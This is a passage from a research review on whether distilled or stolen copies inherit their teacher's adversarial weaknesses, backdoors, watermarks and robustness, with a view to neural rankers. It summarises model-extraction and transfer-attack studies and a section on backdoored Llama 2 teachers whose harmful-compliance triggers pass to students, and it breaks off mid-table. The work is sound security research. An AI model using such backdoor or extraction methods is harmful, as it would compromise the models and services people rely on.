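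*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) is a much larger study, covering more than 4,000 models trained on images, sound and text. In the main experiments, the teacher, its students and the independent models all had the same architecture and starting weights. Students in a further control group learned from a dummy teacher that gave every class equal probability. These students were often the most accurate of all, which suggests that many of distillation's benefits don't depend on what the teacher has learned.

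How closely students resembled a real teacher depended on the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues first used a ResNet50 that had fitted its training labels almost perfectly. Independent models disagreed with it on 15.3% of test images, and distilled students on 15.1%. The researchers then trained a teacher on randomly distorted images, and it got only 84% of its training images right. Independent models disagreed with this teacher on 19.6% of test images, and distilled students on 13.6%. A teacher that has memorised the correct labels gives its students little beyond those labels, at least when they train on the same images.

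Agreement between the second teacher and its students also rose by about 12 points over the best control on images the teacher got wrong, far more than on images it got right. Part of this difference is probably unavoidable, because two accurate models already agree on most images that one of them gets right. The mistakes matter most for inheritance, but Mason-Williams and colleagues measured them on ordinary images, and an adversarial image may exploit something quite different.

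### Weaknesses that pass only to copies

A provider might want to prove that a rival's model is a copy of its own. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for altered images that could serve as evidence because copies would fall for them and independent models would not. (They revised the paper in 2021.) Suppose the original gives an altered image $x$ the wrong label $t$. Let $T_C(x)$ be the share of copies that also answer $t$, and $T_I(x)$ the share of independent models that do. The image's score is

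$$\text{Confer}(x) = T_C(x)\,\big(1 - T_I(x)\big)$$

which is 1 only if every copy and no independent model gives the label $t$.

Finding high-scoring images requires training many models. Using CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 copies on the original's labels and 18 independent models on the correct labels. They then used gradients through all 36 models to adjust each image until its score was high. They tested the resulting images on five copies and five independent models not used in the search.

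| Largest change to any pixel (on a scale of 0 to 1) | Success on copies | Success on independent models | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 43 points | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 23 points | 0.24 |

Larger edits fool more models of every kind, so the gap narrows as the attack gets stronger. An attacker who can make large edits therefore gains less from resemblance to the target. Even the smallest edits fool independent models surprisingly often, given that the model must give one particular wrong label out of nine. Lukas and colleagues found that many of the images swap similar classes, such as cat and dog, which any model is likely to confuse. They also found that independent models trained on the same data were more likely to share the original's weaknesses.

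IPGuard, an earlier fingerprint by Cao and colleagues, did far worse. It used images close to the original model's decision boundary. When Lukas and colleagues rebuilt and tested the method, the images succeeded on 17.6% of retrained copies and 16.3% of independent models. A retrained copy's boundary is in a slightly different place, so an image that barely crosses the original's boundary can easily fall on the wrong side of the copy's. However, Cao and colleagues had not intended IPGuard to detect copies trained from scratch.

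An invented example shows why the choice of images matters. Suppose 100 attack images all fool a teacher. Seventy also fool every similar model, 20 fool no other model, and 10 fool only the teacher's copies. Testing all 100 would give success rates of 80% on copies and 70% on independent models, while testing only the last ten would give 100% and 0%. Both results would be correct, but the first measures how common teacher-specific weaknesses are, and the second shows only that they exist. Ojha and colleagues report the first kind of result, and Lukas and colleagues report the second.

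Even a careful search is an imperfect way to find such attacks. The images scored nearly perfectly on the 36 models used in the search, but their average score on new models was 0.49 at best. Some of the images must have exploited peculiarities of those 36 models, and Lukas and colleagues expected that using more models would help.

A second experiment, on 100 classes from a shrunken version of ImageNet, tested whether the weaknesses survive a change of architecture. The original model was a ResNet20, and Lukas and colleagues allowed changes to the images of up to 0.15.

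| Architecture | Success on copies | Success on independent models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97% | 47% |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% |

The gap is at least 36 points in every row. But all five designs are convolutional, and the search drew on a variety of architectures, so this is an easier test than distilling a transformer into a convolutional network.

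Other results suggest that the copy picks up the weakness from the original's labels. When a thief replaced some of those labels with correct ones, the fingerprint worked less often on the copy as the share of correct labels grew, although it still worked with half of them replaced. The fingerprint also worked more often on copies trained on images from a related collection, CINIC, than on copies trained on the original's training images, even though the CINIC copies were less accurate. That agrees with the later finding of Mason-Williams and colleagues. A teacher mostly gives the correct labels for its own training images but makes more errors on new ones. Thieves usually have to use new data, so their copies may inherit more of the weakness than those of an owner who reuses the training set.

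Two kinds of copy escaped detection. One had been trained on adversarial examples, which made it robust enough that only 15% of the images worked on it at a pixel change of 0.025. The other was pretrained on different images and then trained on the original's labels for CIFAR-10. It passed 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, and Lukas and colleagues suggest that so few updates may not have been enough to carry the weaknesses over. When the same kind of pretrained copy was trained on CINIC images instead, the fingerprint survived. These pretrained copies gave mixed results, and they are the ones most like copies of rankers, which normally start from pretrained language models and need relatively little further training.

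Later research has used the effect without quite settling how strong it is. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) also relies on attacks transferring better to copies than to independent models, but criticises the conferrable method for needing up to 30 trained models. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (2022) reports that a thief can remove such fingerprints with a few rounds of adversarial training, and proposes using ordinary images that the original mislabels instead. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) argues that no fingerprint has strong guarantees and that the main difficulty in testing one is choosing realistic pairs of stolen and independent models. *IrisFP* (2026) still builds fingerprints from adversarial examples, and counts distillation among the ways a thief might disguise a copy.

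The work on fingerprints is less encouraging than it looks for a thief who wants to attack the original model. The search for fingerprints requires the original's weights, which a thief doesn't have. It also discards attacks that fool independent models, although a thief could use them.

### Fidelity on ordinary and adversarial inputs

If a copy's agreement with the original model on ordinary inputs predicted how well attacks transfer between them, a thief could use a simple test to check whether the copy was good enough for developing attacks. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues studied both nearly exact copies and ordinary ones in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019).

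Jagielski and colleagues made the nearly exact copies by working out the original's weights instead of training a student. The output of a simple two-layer network is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease belongs to one hidden unit. An attacker can find a crease by sending inputs along a straight line and looking for where the slope suddenly changes. The size of that change in each input direction reveals the unit's weights, except for their overall scale and sign, which the attacker finds with further queries and a little algebra. For larger networks, the researchers then used some training to correct small errors.

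| Weights in the original | Fidelity on ordinary images | Attacks on the copy that fooled the original |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 99.95% | 100% |
| 400,000 | 99.31% | 100% |

Transfer is already complete at every size here, so it can't rise with fidelity. This confirms the contour argument's prediction for a copy that matches its original almost everywhere, but the experiment doesn't test copies that match less well. It also has no independent model for comparison. The 2019 method needed the network's raw outputs to 64-bit precision and between about 600,000 and 4.8 million queries, and it worked only on two-layer networks.

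Copies trained on the original's outputs agreed with it on 93.4% of ordinary test images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Agreement fell to 67.1% on adversarial images designed using the original and to 60.2% on random noise. An attack may push the copy to a different wrong label from the original's, so the 67.1% is not a transfer rate. But the drop shows that a test on ordinary images can greatly overstate how similarly two models behave on the inputs an attacker would use.

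In the same experiment, when a copy began from the original's starting weights but saw the data in a different order, agreement on adversarial images was 65.3%, no better than with different starting weights. Agreement reached 73.6% only when the copy shared both the starting weights and the data order. An outsider would not know that order, so sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage, at least for these small networks.

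Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, made many copies of each target, using tabular data, medical images and text. Copies with similar fidelity varied considerably in other respects, including how fairly they treated different groups. The study did not measure attacks, but copies that match the target equally well on ordinary inputs could also differ in their adversarial weaknesses, as the egg rankers did. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, lists accuracy, fidelity and transferability as separate measures of a copy.

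### Attacks designed on copied text classifiers

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial text made using a copied model also fools the original, which is the direction of transfer a thief needs. Their targets were classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model also used as the starting point for many neural rankers. Some targets judged whether reviews were favourable, and others sorted news and blog posts by topic. He, Lyu and colleagues trained copies on the targets' answers to other news stories and reviews, then used each copy's gradients to find the words that mattered most and put typing errors into them.

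When the number of queries equalled the size of the target's training set, the target mislabelled between 35.5% and 64.9% of the altered texts, depending on the dataset. For three published gradient-free attack methods, the range was 16.1% to 52.9%. He et al. concluded that the copy makes the target more vulnerable. But they ran all four methods on copies of the target, so the comparison shows only that one way of choosing edits works better than the others. They did not test an independent BERT classifier trained on public news with public labels, which might have served the attacker just as well.

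The rates also count every altered text that the target mislabels. On one of the review datasets, the target already mislabeled 14.5% of unaltered texts. Unless He and colleagues excluded those texts, part of the reported success there reflects errors the target would have made without an attack.

Some indirect evidence suggests that copying helped. With five times as many queries, success rose from 35.5% to 43.3% on one set of reviews, from 47.5% to 53.6% on news and from 64.9% to 76.5% on blogs, although it fell from 48.6% to 47.3% on the other set of reviews. If copying made no difference, better copying should not have raised the rates. But more queries also made the copies better classifiers in general, with accuracy on blogs rising from 88.2% to 92.8%, and a better classifier may be a better surrogate for any target.

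He and colleagues also varied the sizes of the two models on AG News, a collection of news stories. BERT-large has roughly three times as many weights as BERT-base.

| Target | Copy | Accuracy of the copy | Attacks that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |

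The copies' accuracies lie within about one point of each other, but their attack success rates vary by 22 points. Matching the target's size clearly helps. When BERT-base copies were used to attack targets from a different family of language models, RoBERTa or XLNet, success fell to between 27.7% and 36.4%.

The advantage of matching in these figures could come largely from pretraining rather than inheritance, because a matched copy and its target start from the same public weights, and an independent classifier could start from them too. If so, a thief would need to learn only which language model the provider started from. Pretraining also affects how well copying works. In experiments on image classifiers, *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) found that a copy trained from scratch reached 17% lower fidelity when the target had been pretrained than when it had not.

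A better control for a surrogate copied from a target is the same model before it learned from the target. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) made this comparison with chat models and found that attacks transferred better to the target after the surrogate had learned from the target's ordinary answers. Of the text experiments here, this is the clearest sign that copying itself can help an attacker. Greater similarity to the target may not fully explain the result, since *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that a surrogate's smoothness and its similarity to the target were both associated with more successful attacks.

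### Students that break more easily than their teachers

*RoSearch* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether students are more fragile in general than their teachers. It attacked BERT and two smaller language models distilled from it, PKD and AdaBERT, as they classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The attack, TextFooler, replaces words with others of similar meaning, and the altered reviews used on each model were designed against that same model.

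| Model | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Accuracy under attack | Words the attack had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (teacher) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 19.3% |
| AdaBERT (student) | 89.0% | 7.1% | 14.0% |
| PKD (student) | 90.7% | 6.2% | 14.7% |

The students lost more accuracy than their teacher, and the attack needed to change fewer words to fool them. The difference was larger on AG News, where BERT kept 27.0% accuracy under attack and PKD kept 18.7%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the students are fragile partly because they are small and partly because their teacher was not robust either. Their experiment can't separate these causes, since they didn't train equally small models without a teacher.

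The student's size and design seem to matter a great deal. Guo and colleagues also automatically searched student architectures, distilling each candidate from BERT. The architecture they selected kept 45.8% accuracy under attack on the film reviews, with 84.1% on ordinary ones. Accuracy under attack ranged from about 6% to 46% among students of the same teacher, and the most robust student was far more robust than the teacher. If students simply inherited their teacher's fragility, the range should have been much narrower.

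They also tried attacks designed on one model against another, counting only those that had worked on the first. Attacks designed on BERT reduced AdaBERT's accuracy to 53.7% and PKD's to 56.4%. Attacks designed on the other student reduced AdaBERT's accuracy to 56.5% and PKD's to 61.0%, so the teacher was a better source of attacks than a fellow student, but only by 3 to 5 points. Since both students had learned from BERT, this comparison doesn't measure how well an independent model's attacks would have worked.

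The direct attacks are more worrying for an owner, because a company that distils a ranker to save money may end up with one that is easier to fool than the original, whether or not it inherited the teacher's weaknesses. A more robust teacher did not solve the problem in these experiments. Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 12.4% to 21.3%, but the accuracy of an AdaBERT student distilled from it rose only from 7.1% to 7.3%. For image classifiers, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that a teacher's robustness passed on best when many of the attacks designed on the student also fooled the teacher.

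### From labels to rankings

A ranker classifies any pair of documents, A and C, by which comes first, using the sign of $s(q, d_A) - s(q, d_C)$. An attack that moves C above A changes the label, so there is no obvious reason why teacher-specific weaknesses should exist in image classifiers but not in rankers.

The numbers from classifiers are harder to apply to rankers, because a classifier's answer either changes or doesn't, while a document can rise part of the way. In the egg example, the edited advertisement rises from 1.0 to 8.5 and takes first place. Suppose a thief found that edit using a copy, and it raises the score from the original ranker by only 60% as much. The advertisement then reaches 1.0 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 5.5, above document B at 5.0 but below document A at 8.0. The attack succeeds if any rise in rank counts, but fails if the advertisement must come first. Neither the 44% nor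 the 52% reported by Ojha and colleagues can be converted into a success rate under either definition.

Each training example also gives a student ranker less information about its teacher than a student classifier gets. An ImageNet classifier can provide 1,000 probabilities for each photograph, while a reranker provides at most one score for each document. The reranker's owner can make up for some of this difference by scoring many documents.

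Pretraining probably makes adversarial examples transfer more between models even when neither was copied from the other. Most of the copies and independent models in the experiments of Lukas and colleagues were trained from scratch, whereas rankers usually start from a public language model. The attacks also differ. Changing every pixel by 0.01 has no real equivalent in text, and the typing errors and word swaps used on BERT classifiers are closer to what a spammer could put on a web page.

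None of these classifier experiments tests a pair comparable to a reranker teaching a dense retriever. The reranker and retriever are usually both transformers, so they are more alike than a vision transformer and a ResNet18, but only the reranker reads the query and the document together. When Lukas and colleagues copied a model across convolutional designs, the copies kept most of the weaknesses chosen from the original, while the vision transformer's convolutional students kept almost none. A retriever distilled from a reranker could plausibly fall anywhere between these two results.

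## Experiments with planted flaws and robust teachers

Most of the transfer researchers measure when they test natural weaknesses would occur even if the student had been trained independently of the teacher. A clearer test is to give the teacher an artificial property that other models don't have, such as producing wrong outputs whenever the input contains a certain nonsense word. An independently trained model shouldn't respond to that word in the same way, so a student that does almost certainly learned it from its teacher.

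Planted properties may not behave like natural weaknesses, though. A natural weakness is usually a by-product of learning a useful task, and often comes from data or pretrained weights that many models share. A planted property has little to do with the task, and whoever plants it decides how strong it is and how often it shows on ordinary text. Backdoor designers want the flaw to stay hidden until the trigger appears, while watermark designers want the mark to survive copying. Researchers also try the same trigger on teacher and student, which shows whether the two share a flaw, but not whether a thief who doesn't know the trigger could find it.

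### Backdoors in language models

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) started with six backdoored versions of the language model Llama 2, each of which complied with harmful requests more often when its trigger was present. For each of these teachers, the researchers trained a clean Llama 2 to match its word probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. They then tested both teacher and student on 300 harmful requests.

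With the trigger present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of the requests and the students with 0.7% to 5.7%. The trigger did not raise any student's compliance by more than 3 percentage points. Five of the six backdoors were fairly weak even in the teacher, so the best evidence is the sixth, which worked 93.3% of the time on the teacher and 2.0% on the student.

The likely reason is that at most about 1% of the Alpaca instructions contained a trigger, so the students' training data included almost no teacher responses to one. A rare trigger is like the invisible character in the egg example. Starting from closely related models was not enough to transfer the backdoor, since teacher and student were both versions of Llama 2.

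De Muri and colleagues then tested triggers made of several words that are each common in ordinary instructions but rarely appear together. Each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the bad behaviour, usually too little to change what it writes. The student learns these small shifts, and they add up when all the words appear together. The researchers removed every training example that contained a trigger word, and the student's backdoor grew stronger as they gradually put the examples back. Most of the effect came from examples with just one of the words.

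The new backdoors reached success rates of about 60% in some students. The table gives the percentage of responses with the planted behaviour, either complying with a harmful request or answering in French.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, without | French, with trigger | French, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 7B | 25.3 | 5.1 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
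| Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 21.1 | 68.6 | 3.3 |

The figures for harmful requests are harder to interpret because distillation had damaged these students' safety training in general. The Qwen student complied 45.3% of the time with no trigger, and the trigger added only 18 percentage points. In the Mistral student, the trigger added nothing. The French test is clearer because the students almost never answered in French without the trigger, and the trigger raised the rate by 48 to 65 points.

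Mistral comes from a different company than Llama 2 and has different pretrained weights, yet it picked up the French habit at least as fully as the Llama student did. A planted property can therefore pass to a student that doesn't share its teacher's pretrained weights. This fits the idea that students copy their teachers' outputs closely enough to pick up flaws, provided the teachers show those flaws on the training text.

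The attacker also has to guess what text the student's owner will use for training. In a test with Llama 3 models and a trigger chosen for Alpaca, the student complied with 23.9% of harmful requests when it had trained on Alpaca, but only 7.8% when it had trained on users' chat logs and 8.9% when it had trained on programming tasks. Students of a clean teacher complied with about 10%, so the backdoor had little or no effect in the last two cases. The guess might be easier for rankers, since many of them train on the same public collection of web queries.

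These students were trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which show even slight shifts. A thief who can read a ranker's scores would see similar shifts, but one who gets only the ranked order would see them only when two documents have nearly equal scores.

### A teacher that writes "tha"

Mason-Williams and colleagues planted a flaw that the teacher shows all the time. They trained the teacher, a small language model that writes one character at a time, on Shakespeare passages in which they had changed every "the" to "tha". Students learned partly from this teacher's probabilities and partly from the original text. Independent models learned only from the original text, and another control group, as in their main experiments, learned from a dummy teacher with equal probabilities. They then counted how often each model continued "th" with "a" or "e".

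| Model | Weight on the teacher | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | – | 454 | 285 |
| Independent | 0 | 106 | 665 |
| Student | 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student | 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student | 0.9 | 436 | 344 |
| Student of dummy teacher | 0.5 | 115 | 713 |
| Student of dummy teacher | 0.9 | 127 | 826 |

The counts are averages over ten models, except for the teacher's. The independent models' 106 cases of "tha" presumably come from words like "that" and "than". With a weight of 0.1 on the teacher, the students didn't acquire the flaw. With a weight of 0.5, they moved 27% of the way from the independent models' count to the teacher's, and with 0.9 they moved 95% of the way. The dummy teacher had little effect on "tha", so the change came from what the altered teacher had learned, not from the training method.

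The loss function explains the uneven growth. If the teacher's weight is $\alpha$, the gradient for a wrong character $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p^S_k - \alpha\,p^T_k$$

where $z_k$ is the student's raw score for that character, and $p^S_k$ and $p^T_k$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for it. Training stops pushing when $p^S_k = \alpha\,p^T_k$. Suppose the teacher gives "a" a probability of 0.7 and "e" a probability of 0.3. The student will aim to give "a" a probability of 0.07, 0.35 or 0.63 at the three weights in the table. It prefers "a" to "e" only when $0.7\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, which requires a weight above about 0.71. Below that, the student has absorbed part of the flaw, but its first choice is still correct.

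A thief who trains only on the target's outputs gives the teacher a weight of 1, as does an owner who trains with Margin-MSE, which leaves out the relevance labels. Ojha and colleagues gave the teacher far less weight than the correct labels in some of their tests on natural weaknesses, so a thief's copy might inherit more of its teacher's weaknesses than their students did.

But "the" appears constantly in the student's training data, so the teacher's error does too. A backdoor with a rare trigger is the opposite extreme, and a natural weakness in a ranker probably falls somewhere in between. If a ranker overvalues a stock phrase, ordinary pages with that phrase will reveal the error, but its reaction to a strange string of characters may never appear in the training data.

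### Watermarks in embedding services

Some researchers plant a watermark in an embedding service so that its provider can recognise copies. The service slightly alters some of the vectors it returns, and a model trained on those vectors learns the alterations too. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scheme, called GeoMark.

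The provider chooses a secret text and computes its vector $w$. It then picks five other vectors, called anchors, which lie far from $w$ and from one another, and marks out the 4% of texts closest to each anchor. When a customer sends a text whose vector $e$ falls in one of these five neighbourhoods, the service returns

$$e' = \frac{e + 0.4\,w}{\|e + 0.4\,w\|}$$

which points slightly more towards the secret vector. At most about 20% of texts are affected, and the returned vectors have an average cosine of at least 0.975 with the originals.

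To test a suspected copy, the provider has it produce vectors for the secret text, some texts from inside the neighbourhoods and some from outside. If the model learned from watermarked vectors, the vectors of the inside texts should be closer to the secret text's vector than those of the outside texts. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one. Chen and colleagues count a p-value below 0.05 as detection.

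They copied OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 model, with the watermark added to its vectors, into a student based on BERT. They did this with four collections of text and detected the watermark every time. They also tried several ways in which a thief might remove it. The results for film reviews, where the signal was weakest, were:

| What the thief did | p-value | Accuracy in judging reviews |
|---|---|---|
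| Copied without trying to remove the watermark | below $10^{-10}$ | 93.2% |
| Paraphrased the texts by machine translation | below 0.002 | 93.5% |
| Paraphrased the texts with GPT-4o-mini | below $10^{-4}$ | 92.4% |
| Shifted the order of the numbers in each vector | below $10^{-10}$ | 93.6% |
| Kept 1,024 of the 1,536 numbers | below $10^{-7}$ | 93.4% |
| Removed patterns that suspicious vectors shared | below $10^{-6}$ | 88.2% |
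| Copied a service with no watermark | above 0.38 | 93.5% |

No method removed the watermark, but translation weakened it, reducing the inside texts' extra cosine similarity to the secret text from 0.033 to 0.013.

Earlier schemes were easier to defeat. Several altered a vector only when the text contained certain words. Shetty (2025) found in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* that a thief could usually remove such watermarks by paraphrasing the texts. Shetty's alternative, WET, applies a secret linear transformation to every vector and survives paraphrasing. But when Chen and colleagues shifted the order of the numbers in the vectors, they could no longer detect WET in any of the four collections.

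A watermarking scheme can also raise false alarms. *RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the space of vectors into regions, gives each marked region its own secret vector and reports a copy if the test for any region is positive. Its watermark survived every removal method that Yang, Cheng and colleagues tried on film reviews. However, when Chen and colleagues rebuilt the scheme, it reported a watermark in copies of an unwatermarked service for three of the four collections, in two cases with a p-value below $10^{-10}$. Running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm, but not nearly enough to explain values that low. Chen and colleagues suggest that texts in some regions are naturally closer to their region's secret vector.

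Chen and colleagues tested a competitor's method from its published description, so this result is less certain than one from the original code. Their own scheme raised no such false alarms, but they ran each experiment only three times per collection, too few to show that false alarms are rare. The two groups also got different results for WARDEN, one of the earlier schemes. Yang and colleagues could not detect it on film reviews after paraphrasing by machine translation, while Chen and colleagues could.

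If a watermark survives and the test is reliable, it is strong evidence that the suspect model learned from the provider's vectors, directly or through another copy. It doesn't show that the copying was unauthorised. The provider also needs proof that it chose the secret beforehand, since anyone could find a pattern in a model and call it a watermark. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume that the owner stores the watermark data, with a timestamp, on a trusted platform.

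A surviving watermark shows that a copy can inherit a small, systematic quirk by training on ordinary texts. But the thief trains directly on the altered vectors and never sees how the target treats adversarial documents, so the watermark's presence or absence does not reliably show whether the copy has the original's adversarial weaknesses.

Xiao and colleagues studied watermarks in classifiers and proved a related limit for linear models. If the target's outputs on the thief's queries are all at right angles to its outputs on the watermark data, the copy can't reproduce the watermark behaviour. A watermark that survives copying therefore has to overlap with the ordinary task. They also developed a removal method that retrains the copy on heavily altered images with random labels. It cut the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%, while their new watermark still worked at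 least 70.15% of the time after copying and attempted removal.

That removal method works by moving the copy's decision boundary, which may be a problem for a thief who wants to attack the original. The more the boundary moves, the less likely attacks designed on the copy are to transfer to the original. A thief who only wants to sell a rival service doesn't have this problem.

### Students of robust teachers

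Researchers can also make a teacher robust to attack, usually by adversarial training, in which the model is trained on inputs altered to fool it. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested whether students acquire this robustness from unaltered images alone. The table shows how often teachers and their students classified images correctly under a white-box attack. Every student was a MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

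| Images | Teacher | Teacher under attack | Student under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, adversarial training | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 56.6% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 28.4% | 1.3% |

The students in the first two rows had the same design and never saw an attack in training, but one had no robustness and the other had most of its teacher's robustness. This is good evidence that a teacher's outputs on ordinary images can determine how a student behaves on adversarial ones. However, the two teachers also differed on ordinary images, where the ordinary ResNet18 was 94.8% accurate and the robust one 76.5%. Each student's accuracy on these images was similar to its teacher's.

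The much larger WideResNets passed on far less robustness. On CIFAR-10, the student of the adversarially trained WideResNet was more accurate than its teacher on ordinary images (92.5% against 84.4%), so it had not copied the teacher closely. As in the "tha" experiment, the weight on the teacher affected the result. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the correct labels a weight of 5% on CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy on ordinary images rose from 25.5% to 75.9%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 1.3% to 0.02%.

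Goldblum and colleagues got better results by including attacks in the distillation. They altered each training image to fool the student, then trained the student to match the teacher's answer for the unaltered image. With the robust ResNet18 as teacher, the student's accuracy under attack rose from 38.2% to 50.2%, higher than the teacher's own.

Even with this kind of training, a more robust teacher may produce a less robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* compares different teachers for the same small student. A teacher with 73.7% accuracy under attack produced a student with 44.1%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced one with 52.2%. Teacher size alone does not explain this, since teachers of the same architecture gave very different results.

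Only 20% of the attacks designed on the student worked on the more robust of these two teachers, compared with 98% for the less robust one. The more robust teacher was also very confident about the altered images, and its student overfitted. That student's accuracy under attack on new images peaked during training and then fell by 5.4 points, compared with 0.15 points for the other student.

Lee and Chung (2026) offer an explanation in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. Some training images depend on features that a large network can use robustly but a small one can't. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of several designs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using adversarial training or distillation. All 60 small MobileNetV2 networks failed on the same 8,979 images, while the 60 networks of the largest WideResNet design shared only 1,559 failures.

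They then analysed a simplified case with two classes, in which the student can't detect the feature that identifies certain images. Its score $f_S$ for those images starts near zero, meaning that it has no preference. Let $f_T$ be the teacher's score for the correct class and $\sigma(f_T)$ the probability the teacher gives that class. Their loss then pushes the student's score upwards with a strength of

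$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_S}\bigg|_{f_S=0} = \sigma(f_T) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The push is zero when the teacher's prediction is uncertain, because $\sigma(f_T)$ is then one half, and it is close to one half when the prediction is certain. The student can't use the real feature, so it can raise its score only by memorising random noise in the image. Lee and Chung proved that this noise eventually outweighs the robust features the student has learned.

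The best teacher for a small student therefore makes low-confidence predictions on the images the student can't learn robustly. A similar mismatch between teacher and student could arise when an owner distils a hardened reranker into a dense retriever. The reranker's scores may be confident because it compares the query and document word by word, which the retriever can't do.

### Robust models in an attacker's hands

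A stolen copy can also inherit robustness. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) copied image classifiers from their outputs and found that copies of adversarially trained models resisted attacks better than copies of ordinary models. The adversarially trained models were also easier to copy. Their copies reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of ordinary models, using less than three quarters as many queries.

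A robust copy might also be a better surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) designed attacks on four image classifiers and tried them on eight larger networks, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
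|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Switching from an ordinary to a robust surrogate lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 35 points and that of ordinary targets by 6. The two columns are harder to compare with each other because adversarially trained networks often make more mistakes on unaltered images. The large effect on robust targets agrees with Djilani and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer better between similarly robust models. But they also found that ordinary surrogates worked better against an ordinary target, so the smaller effect on ordinary targets may depend on the attack and the models.

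Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates independently, so the advantage they measured doesn't depend on copying. An attacker facing a hardened ranker could get some of that advantage by adversarially training a public model. Stealing the hardened ranker might produce a surrogate that is both robust and closer to the target, but Khaled and colleagues measured only how well their copies resisted attacks, and didn't use those copies to attack the originals.

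## Experiments that copy a ranker and attack the original

A thief who wants to use a stolen ranker against its owner has to copy it, design edits on the copy, and try them on the original. *Order-Disorder* does all three with two public rerankers, copying them from their ordered lists alone. It also tests edits designed on an independently trained ranker, which several later attacks of the same kind do not, but only against one of the two targets.

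### Copying from ordered lists

Liu and colleagues targeted versions of two pretrained language models, BERT-Large and MiniLM, that other developers had trained to rank passages on MS MARCO, a large public collection of web queries. They ran 6,980 of its queries through each target and kept the top 25 passages for each query, plus four chosen at random from the rest. This gave the copy about 2.7 million pairs of passages to learn from.

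The copy was a BERT-base ranker that gives each passage two numbers, $a$ and $b$. When the target ranks passage $i$ above passage $j$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,b_i-b_j}}{e^{\,a_i-a_j}+e^{\,b_i-b_j}} \;=\; \log\big(1+e^{\,u_j-u_i}\big), \qquad u = b-a$$

With $u$ as the student's score, this is the same loss that Schlatt and colleagues used to distil a ranker from orderings. Before this stage, the attacker trained the copy in basic ranking using Natural Questions, a public set of Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages, and so did not need the target's training data.

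### What 77% agreement means

Liu and colleagues found that, on average, 77.0% of MiniLM's top ten passages were also in its copy's top ten. They tested 43 queries from TREC DL 2019, a benchmark similar to MS MARCO.

Their other measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the whole lists but gives more weight to the top. If $A_d$ is the share of passages that two lists have in common in their first $d$ places, then

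$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1} p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

At the paper's setting of $p = 0.7$, the first depth gets 30% of the weight and the first ten depths get 97%. The copy of MiniLM scored 66.1%. Although the lists had 1,000 passages, this score barely reflects how the two rankers order the bottom of the list, where the attacked passages start.

One can compare each copy with the target it did not learn from to see how much of the agreement is specific to the target it copied.

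| Ranker | Top-ten overlap with MiniLM | Top-ten overlap with BERT-Large |
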